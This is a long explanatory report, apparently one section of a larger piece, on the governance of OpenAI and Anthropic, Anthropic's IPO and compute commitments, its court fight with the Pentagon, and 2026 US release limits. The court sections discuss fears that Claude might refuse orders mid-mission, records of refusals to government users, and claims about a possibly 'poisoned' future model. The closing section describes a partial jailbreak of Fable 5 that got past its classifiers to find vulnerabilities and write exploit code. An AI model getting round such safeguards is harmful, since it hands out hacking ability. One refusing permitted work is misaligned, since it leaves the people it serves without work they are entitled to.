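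A model that includes only the United States and China cannot represent any of this. Neither government took part, and if all 700 people had moved to Microsoft, America would have had the same researchers and chips as before, so the model would have shown no change.

### The 2025 recapitalisation

After Altman returned, the non-profit formally remained in control, but OpenAI still needed investors who disliked having their profits capped. It first proposed that the non-profit give up control. It abandoned that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both officials supervise charities and could have sued over the sale of a charity's assets.

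On 28 October 2025 the capped-profit company became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft received about 27 percent. Employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

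The Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can remove them. This right doesn't depend on its 26 percent, so it should survive when new investors dilute the stake. The attorneys general also obtained several commitments in return for not opposing the deal:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
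- A safety and security committee stays within the Foundation and can stop the release of a model.
- The chair of that committee may not sit on the company's board, and within a year the Foundation had to have at least two such separate directors.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice of significant changes to its governance.

These terms are stronger than the ones OpenAI first offered, but nearly the same people sat on both boards at the start, so the Foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves. They also knew that most of the directors who voted to fire Sam Altman in 2023 had lost their seats.

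The agreement may be changed. One critic told Fortune (2026) in June that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the structure, should it make selling shares at a reasonable valuation difficult. OpenAI has since postponed its IPO. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, Brockman thinks the company could be ready to go public in 2027, and it has meanwhile been seeking private funding at a $1.25 trillion valuation.

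The governments that mattered here were two American states enforcing charity law. They had to decide what a non-profit may do with its assets, which has little to do with rivalry with China.

### Anthropic's classes of shares

Around the time of Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't, TIME reports. Anthropic had a different structure, which it had to describe in detail when it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares:

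| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share |
| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires it |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1 percent of the total on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |

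Only Class A and Class N shares carry a claim on the company's profits. Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer.

Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the Class F share's votes adjust so that it always carries 50.1 percent of the total, however many new shares Anthropic sells. Each of seven founders has one vote on how to use it, and four can settle an ordinary matter, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can't decide alone. The other six are Daniela Amodei (his sister and the company's president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, who is often called a co-founder too, isn't among them.

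Anthropic's founders own about 10 percent of the company. A founder can sell or give away 98 percent of the stock they held at the flotation before losing their vote, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If all the founders did so, four of them could still win any general vote while together owning roughly a tenth of one percent of the company. The founders could therefore fulfil their non-binding pledges to give away 80 percent of their shares and keep their votes. They could also eventually make decisions for the company with little of their own money at risk.

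The arrangement ends 450 days after the number of eligible founders has stayed below three for 90 consecutive days. Anthropic then takes back the Class F share without paying for it, and Class A holders elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. They can't replace all of these directors at once, because the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* compares this with the US Senate and notes that companies once favoured such boards as a defence against hostile takeovers. Anthropic has long warned about authoritarians gaining control of AI, so it can cite the threat from foreign powers as one argument for takeover defences that also protect its management.

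### How the trust works and who can overrule it

The Long-Term Benefit Trust dates from 2023. It is meant to have five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, none of whom may have a financial interest in Anthropic. They choose most of the directors but don't run the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* stresses that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. The directors it appoints presumably can, since boards normally appoint and dismiss chief executives. So Anthropic's chief executive could be dismissed by the board, as OpenAI's was on 17 November 2023, at least in law, if the trustees first appointed directors who were willing to do it.

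Keeping them in place would be harder. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. A paper covered in the article treated this as the key difference from OpenAI. The October filing gives the founders and employees a larger role. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the filing on his blog thezvi, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees have this influence through their Class E shares, which Anthropic distributes almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

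On that reading, Anthropic's share structure gives its founders and staff roughly the power over the trust that their counterparts at OpenAI gained over the board by threatening to leave. Two of OpenAI's founders and nearly all its employees opposed the board. The same alliance at Anthropic would defeat the trust, without staff needing job offers elsewhere, such as Microsoft's offer to OpenAI employees. The trust is much stronger if the founders and staff disagree with each other. It could also resist investors who wanted to replace the founders' policy with a more profitable one, unless the founders wanted that too.

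Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The trust's majority on the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from needing a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, so she has a say in who becomes a director.

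Employees may not keep the informal power they had in 2023. Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, wrote 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to figures in Mint. A walkout is less of a threat if the software can do much of the work. But each employee who directs that software now accounts for far more of the output, and Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

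### What a tenth of the ordinary shares can decide

A pension fund that bought 10 percent of Anthropic's Class A shares would have 4.99 percent of the general votes, because all Class A shares together have 49.9 percent. At the offer price in November, the stake would have cost up to $110 billion, since Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) gives a value of about $1.1 trillion for all the shares then in existence.

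| Decision | The fund's share of the vote | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Electing the majority of the directors | None | The trust |
| Electing the other directors | About 5 percent | Any four founders |
| A shareholder proposal, or a merger that the board has approved | About 5 percent | Any four founders |
| The same general votes when the founders have no majority | About 10 percent | Class A holders |
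| Which models to train and when to release them | None | Management and the board |

The fourth row applies when the founders can't agree. The votes of the Class F share then generally follow the split among Class A holders, as long as enough of them take part, so the fund has its 4.99 percent plus a tenth of the founders' 50.1 percent. When the founders agree, the fund can't win even with every other Class A holder on its side. Anthropic warned buyers that they couldn't change an outcome "regardless of how they vote".

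Delaware law gives the fund a few more rights. Holders of a class of shares normally vote separately on charter changes that would harm that class, and in such a vote the fund's 10 percent would count in full. The fund could also sue the directors for failing to balance profit with the public purpose. Smaller investors can also sue, because a $2 million stake is enough in a listed company. But courts give directors wide discretion, and people who own no shares can't sue on these grounds, even though the public purpose is meant to benefit them.

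The fund is free to sell its shares. A large sale would put pressure on Anthropic by lowering the share price, but the fund would also take a loss on the shares it sold later. Google or Amazon would have even less say than the fund at a shareholder meeting if they held the same number of Class N shares, but they have other ways to influence the company.

### From $417 billion to $900 billion

Anthropic has promised its suppliers enormous sums for compute. Press reports of the total differ by a factor of two, mainly because they count different things:

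| Reported total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $417 billion | Leases of computing capacity and infrastructure that start in future |
| $518 billion | Expected spending with six partners, from a draft seen in September |
| $782–807 billion | Every deal named in the October filing, including upper limits and estimates |
| $895.4 billion | Contractual obligations in the November amendment |

*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported the $417 billion lease figure on the day of the filing. It excludes the minimum amounts that Anthropic must spend with cloud companies, which came to about $265.6 billion at the end of June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Together they total about $683 billion. Anthropic had also reserved capacity worth an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for 2028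 to 2031, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. Adding that gives $808 billion to $833 billion, close to the sum Tom's Hardware reached by adding up the individual deals.

The figures agree only approximately. Anthropic signed more contracts after June, and Tom's Hardware counted a deal for Nvidia chips owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX at its upper limit of $120.5 billion.

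CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* covers the earlier September draft. About 80 percent of the $518 billion was in commitments that Anthropic couldn't cancel or had to pay for whether or not it used the capacity. The rest was mainly the SpaceX contract, which was then capped at $84.5 billion. That cap rose by $36 billion between the September draft and the October filing.

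Anthropic published its own total, $895.4 billion, a week after the filing. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* attributes about $320 billion of this to purchase commitments. The other $575 billion was presumably mostly leases. Anthropic left out a further $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments because they had no fixed amount. The $895.4 billion total is the best figure for what the company owes under its contracts, but the payments run until 2045. Mint, which gives a slightly higher total of $900.9 billion, reports that about half is due by the end of 2030, or a little over $100 billion a year.

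### What the commitments require

Tom's Hardware instead spread the five largest stated deals over their terms and estimated the yearly bill at $103 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, a rate of about $68 billion a year.

Anthropic also has to cover marketing and fees to partners that sell its models, which took about 19 cents of every dollar it earned in the first half of 2026. If that share stayed the same, the company would need revenue of about $127 billion a year to pay for the five deals, before any salaries. That is nearly double its third-quarter rate. Reaching it is plausible, since annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October alone, to $81 billion, but the growth would have to continue for some time.

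Anthropic has some flexibility in meeting its commitments. From early 2027 it can leave the SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice, which would save about $37 billion of the $103 billion a year. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that about $70 billion of the company's commitments fall due within 12 months. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and bank credit at the end of September, before it raised about $105 billion more from its flotation and a private share sale.

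If Anthropic stopped selling a model because it was dangerous, it would lose the revenue and still owe the minimum payments under the contracts. Pausing the training of new models would be much cheaper at first, because the company could sell some of the freed capacity. At least two thirds of its spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, and customers wanted more than it could supply. The pause would reduce revenue a few months later, when a competitor released a better model and customers began to leave.

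### Suppliers who are also shareholders

Anthropic's suppliers can influence it without votes. Google, for instance, rents it chips, invests in it, sells Anthropic's models to cloud customers and competes with it. Anthropic told investors that the multiple roles of Google, Amazon and Microsoft give them incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that it would suffer if they cut off its compute or raised the price.

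Long contracts give both sides some protection. Google can't easily end a deal that runs until 2033, and only a default allows either party to cancel the leases with Broadcom, which makes Google's chips. Anthropic has also started to lease chips directly and put them in data centres that other companies run for it, so that it depends less on its competitors.

The arrangement with Broadcom gives Anthropic a financial reason to move quickly, without giving Broadcom a vote. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, Anthropic may pay some of its rent by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes that carry 9 percent interest and can convert into shares. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent and Broadcom can convert the notes at 85 percent of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost Anthropic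 about $1.7 billion more a year, and converting at the discount would dilute other shareholders more. A board that wanted to hold back a profitable model would have to take this into account.

### The flotation and its political risks

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78. It sold about 956 million shares and the founders sold about 24 million, for a total of $81.3 billion. Each founder made about $280 million. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. Most of these companies make or rent out the chips that Anthropic will spend the money on.

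The IPO, the largest on record, valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and similar rights. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17 percent above the offer price.

Buyers had 88 risk factors to read, and Hoffman and colleagues put "Trump risk" in their headline alongside founder control and giant losses. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company fell out with the Trump administration. The founders' 50.1 percent cannot stop a government from refusing to buy or telling its contractors not to.

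Democrats could also cause political trouble for Anthropic. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reports that some investors feared new regulation from a Democratic-led Congress and the public's growing hostility to AI. Much of that hostility concerns data centres. Anthropic listed delays in permits and power connections among its risks, and in February it had promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* says the company was still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centres. American voters and local officials could therefore slow Anthropic down in ways its shareholders can't.

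### Do investors force speed?

Investors helped bring Altman back after OpenAI's directors dismissed him. This is good evidence that investors can protect a chief executive they like, especially when the staff are on their side. It is weaker evidence that they demanded speed, because the directors had complained about Altman's honesty and never showed that they had dismissed him for moving too fast. Even so, the episode is often described as investors defeating safety.

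Anthropic is a better test of whether shareholders push AI companies to hurry, because its investors have so few votes. It has hurried anyway. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141 billion and still had about $131 billion, so it had little financial need to please investors. Mowshowitz reads its filing as a plan to have AI do AI research, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. That pressure comes more from other companies than from shareholders, and it would exist even if the founders owned every share.

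In the autumn of 2026 many investors were nervous about spending. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers thought in early October that Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, and that a month later some were considering $1.1 trillion. Anthropic kept signing contracts, and announced a $63 billion deal to finance Broadcom equipment on the same day that it filed its prospectus.

Investors' money makes rapid AI development possible, and companies then commit that money to contracts that make it hard to slow down. This is most true of lenders and suppliers such as Broadcom, which have written revenue conditions into their terms. It is much less true of ordinary shareholders, whose main option is to sell their shares.

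### Does founder control protect safety?

The case for founder control is that somebody has to be able to turn down money. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic warns in its filing that the structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term. Shareholders can't remove a founder for making such a decision, though they might at a conventional company.

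This protects whatever the founders want to do, including going faster. Anthropic's record is mixed. In September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion, it published a policy that "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safeguards. Its employees told one critic more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. The founders were running the company, the trust already existed, and there were no public shareholders to press for the change. Anthropic was worried about falling behind competitors that hadn't made the same promise.

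The founders also have a lot of money at stake, since their shares were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. They may well give most of it away, but people who plan to donate their money still have a reason to want more of it. The seven have worked together since before Anthropic existed and may all make the same mistake. Requiring four votes protects the company from one reckless founder, but not from a shared belief that it has to stay ahead to keep AI safe.

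OpenAI's experience isn't evidence for founder control either. Altman held no special class of shares, and the board had the legal right to dismiss him. He returned because the people the company needed preferred him to the board. Anthropic's founders would probably have similar support from their staff in a crisis, and they also have 50.1 percent of the votes.

When the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. The new shareholders can't force him to break or keep that promise.

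## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use

Anthropic had resisted political pressure before it went public. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California set aside one designation, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other.

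### From a contract to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. By January 2026 the military policy allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but it had always ruled out the two disputed uses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret clearance while those limits were in place. Anthropic was also the first frontier company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review.

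In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a new platform for military staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose targets without a human, and that a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was never written to address, so a promise to obey the law wouldn't be enough.

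Tension grew after an Anthropic executive asked one of the Pentagon's software vendors about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, but officials began to ask whether they could rely on Claude in the middle of a mission.

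On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat treated Claude as essential, although the first would have removed it from the Pentagon. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

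### Announcement first, paperwork later

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, over an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. Hegseth then published his own post, directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and declaring that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it.

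Taken literally, Hegseth's post threatened Anthropic's survival. Google, which supplies the Pentagon with AI models and Anthropic with chips, would have had to choose between them. The government later conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to order such a boycott, but he never withdrew the post.

On 3 March he signed the formal determination. Its reasons came from a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, had written the day before. Michael was also negotiating the contract with Amodei, and Pentagon rules assign this kind of risk assessment to the undersecretary for intelligence. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude and barred contractors from using it in Pentagon work.

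### Two laws and two courts

On 9 March Anthropic sued in a California court and in the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington. Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures challenged in the California case on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war.

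The two laws define a supply-chain risk in similar words, and the outcome depended on the differences.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might interfere with the product | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
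| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September |

Congress passed Section 3252 because it worried in 2010 that the globalisation of the technology industry had left military systems open to attack. Lin held that the law covers covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a supplier that argues openly over contract terms isn't an adversary, however stubborn it is. The government argued that a company this hostile might turn to sabotage if it didn't get its way, but Lin found no evidence for that.

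She also examined what Anthropic could do to Claude once the military had it. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, change a deployed model or switch it off. Anthropic can update Claude only by replacing the whole model, after the Pentagon and the cloud providers have tested the new version. In March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. By the summer the government had dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do the same.

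She also found procedural faults. Hegseth was required to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they wouldn't work, but his letters didn't discuss any.

### What counts as manipulation

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion on Section 4713 of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to National Law Review, the majority reasoned that "manipulate" doesn't always imply bad intent, and that the law covers what a supplier does to its product, whatever the motive. On this reading, deliberately training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation because it changes how the product works. RedState reports that Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that manipulation of Claude was a "certainty" rather than just a risk.

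The majority then had to decide whether the danger was serious enough. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas pointed to tasks Claude had refused to do for government users and to the argument over the operation abroad. He reasoned that if Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training, a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage" when commanders needed it.

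Those facts look weaker in Lin's account. The refusals she describes came from the commercial version of Claude, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using instead of the government version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he didn't object to the operation. But the D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was involved. And Anthropic does train every new version of Claude, so it has a way to build its policies into one.

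Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, relying on the rule that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the words before it. Because "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", she would have limited it to deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that a broader reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier makes the related objection that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words point to different threats.

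Henderson's reading seems better, mainly because the majority's is so hard to limit. Every software company decides what its product won't do. National Law Review gives the example of a provider that can cut off a customer for not paying its bill. Such a provider could "deny" the government access to its system, which is one of the effects the law describes. Section 4713 also requires that an exclusion be necessary and no milder measure be reasonably available. These conditions could have limited the majority's reading, but the judges accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a review of each system that used Claude.

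### Did the Pentagon punish speech?

Both courts can be right about the two statutes. Section 3252 requires a bad motive, and Katsas accepted that Lin had reasonably found none. The courts disagree much more directly about the First Amendment, which bars the government from punishing people or companies for protected speech.

Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the Pentagon's actions. In his post, Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk from Anthropic had grown partly because the company was becoming more hostile in the press. No one at the Pentagon had called the usage limits a security risk in the two years they had been in force.

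The D.C. Circuit found no causal connection between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. In the court's view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused an essential contract term. The court noted that the company had called for limits on AI for years without retaliation, and that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with it after its published criticism. Lin saw the continued talks as evidence against the Pentagon, because officials willing to sign a contract with Anthropic couldn't really have believed that it was a saboteur.

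Both reasons probably played a part. Lin concluded that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have been enough for Anthropic to avoid the measures. That seems doubtful, because Hegseth had offered that deal three days earlier. Anthropic's refusal therefore explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying from the company. It explains much less well why Hegseth tried to stop every military supplier from dealing with Anthropic, or why he announced the punishment on social media before anyone had written the assessment. The D.C. Circuit upheld a narrower exclusion that covers only Pentagon work.

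The courts also disagreed on whether the government had to hear Anthropic before designating it a supply chain risk. Lin held that it did, because the matter was not urgent, but the D.C. Circuit accepted a hearing afterwards. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that the judges pointed to the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute.

### The position in November 2026

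On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question.

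The court had not decided by 20 November. Full rehearings are rare, but Morse thinks this one is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling removes the legal basis for Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott, but it doesn't require anyone to buy from Anthropic.

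### Rivals, employees and investors

Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. GenAI.mil, which opened to 3 million staff in December 2025, already included Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to the British research institute Chatham House. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told staff in a memo that the safeguards OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on were "safety theater".

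The deal weakened Anthropic's position, however effective the deal's safeguards were. A supplier's refusal matters much less when a competitor is willing to sell a similar product. If the leading American companies had all insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, do without frontier models, or try to compel a company to comply.

Some of the competitors' employees took Anthropic's side. In the California case, 38 people from major AI companies argued that the measures would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in Washington, in a personal capacity. These filings were much milder than the employees' threat to leave that restored Sam Altman at OpenAI in 2023, and milder than the 2018 protest by Google employees against Project Maven, a military AI programme. According to Chatham House,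 that protest made Google limit its involvement, but several large technology companies now take part in the project openly.

Most of the investors that filed in court were not ones Anthropic depends on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket lists a joint brief from the Omidyar Network, the Nathan Cummings Foundation and other investors, many of them with social or religious aims. It lists no brief from Google or Amazon in their own names, although both own shares in Anthropic. Four technology trade associations did file a joint brief. In all, fifteen briefs filed in April supported Anthropic and one supported the Pentagon.

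### What it cost Anthropic

The contract brought in at most about $100 million a year, or roughly 0.15 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The company risked losing more revenue from customers who also sold to the government.

In the weeks before Lin's first order, more than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about the risks of working with it. One partner, which had paid Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to another company's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The California court also accepted Anthropic's unrebutted estimate that, if the full measures returned, the company would lose between 50 and 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026.

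The company's later results show little sign of such damage. The D.C. Circuit mentioned reports that Anthropic's value had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion, and its flotation in November valued it higher still. These valuations don't establish that the measures were harmless, because Lin had suspended the broadest ones after four weeks and Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute.

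### The supplier's veto

The Pentagon has a serious point about reliability. A commander needs to know in advance what a system will do, and can't stop to negotiate with its maker. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but needing its approval during an attack could give it a veto. Amodei is also not accountable to voters, who can remove a president who uses force badly.

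Both sides worried that Claude was unpredictable. The Pentagon feared that Claude might refuse an order in combat, and Anthropic feared that it might attack the wrong people. Because Anthropic trained the model, it has knowledge about the second risk that the Pentagon needs. It has less claim to special knowledge about surveillance, where it objected to gaps in the law that Congress would normally decide whether to close. Even so, a company can decline to sell a service it considers wrong, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

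The Pentagon's concern about a veto is therefore a good reason to end the contract, but a much weaker reason to declare a supplier a national-security risk. The government's best reply is that cancelling its own contract would not have removed Claude from other contractors' products, some of which the military uses. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors. A ban on Claude in weapons and command systems would also have addressed most of the Pentagon's stated concern.

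The designation may discourage other AI companies from taking precautions. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief from 17 former officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence. The officials argue that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. A company with less money than Anthropic and more government business would probably give in sooner.

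### Excluding a company the government needs

The government never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so nobody knows whether it could have compelled the company to supply Claude without limits. Excluding Anthropic was easier but meant giving up a product that Hegseth had praised three days earlier.

The government was soon dealing with Anthropic again. In April Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, its model for finding software vulnerabilities, and senior White House staff discussed working with the company on it. The California court cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which was defending its designation of Anthropic in court at the time.

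Exclusion works best against a company that depends on government contracts and sells nothing the government can't buy elsewhere. Anthropic had plenty of other customers, and officials still wanted its models for some purposes. Hegseth's boycott, aimed at Anthropic's suppliers and business customers, could have done much more harm, but Lin stopped it. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business but kept its two limits, and the Pentagon found other suppliers without giving up its "all lawful uses" rule.

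A model that includes only the United States and China cannot represent this dispute, because it treats the American government and American companies as one player. If anything, it would predict that a government racing China would hold on to one of its best AI developers. The Cairo Review expected that a government dependent on an AI model its maker could withdraw would be pushed towards taking control of the company. Hegseth threatened something like that on 24 February, but eventually chose to push Anthropic out.

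In the posts that announced the break, Trump and Hegseth presented it as a question of who commands the American military, and neither mentioned China. The 17 former officials cited competition with China as a reason the Pentagon shouldn't cut itself off from Anthropic's models.

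## US government limits on the release of new models in summer 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about the government's own use of Claude, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted who else could use Anthropic's models. It barred foreigners from the two newest ones, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers in response. The public model became available again almost three weeks later. In the meantime, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed.

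On 2 June, ten days before the ban, President Trump issued a much milder order. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack, as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains. They also had to design a voluntary framework for companies to show the government powerful models before release. The order stated that this part did not authorise compulsory licensing.

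### The ban on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a few approved partners for cyber defence. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous hacking requests. Anyone who got past the classifiers might gain abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell widely.

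Researchers at Amazon found a partial "jailbreak", or way around the model's safeguards, for Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June Anthropic received a directive to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had described the jailbreak only orally.

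Anthropic called the ban a misunderstanding. By its account, the technique was asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws, which is everyday work for people who defend computer systems. It also said that every other model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that's right, foreign hackers could still get everything in the report from a Chinese company's model.

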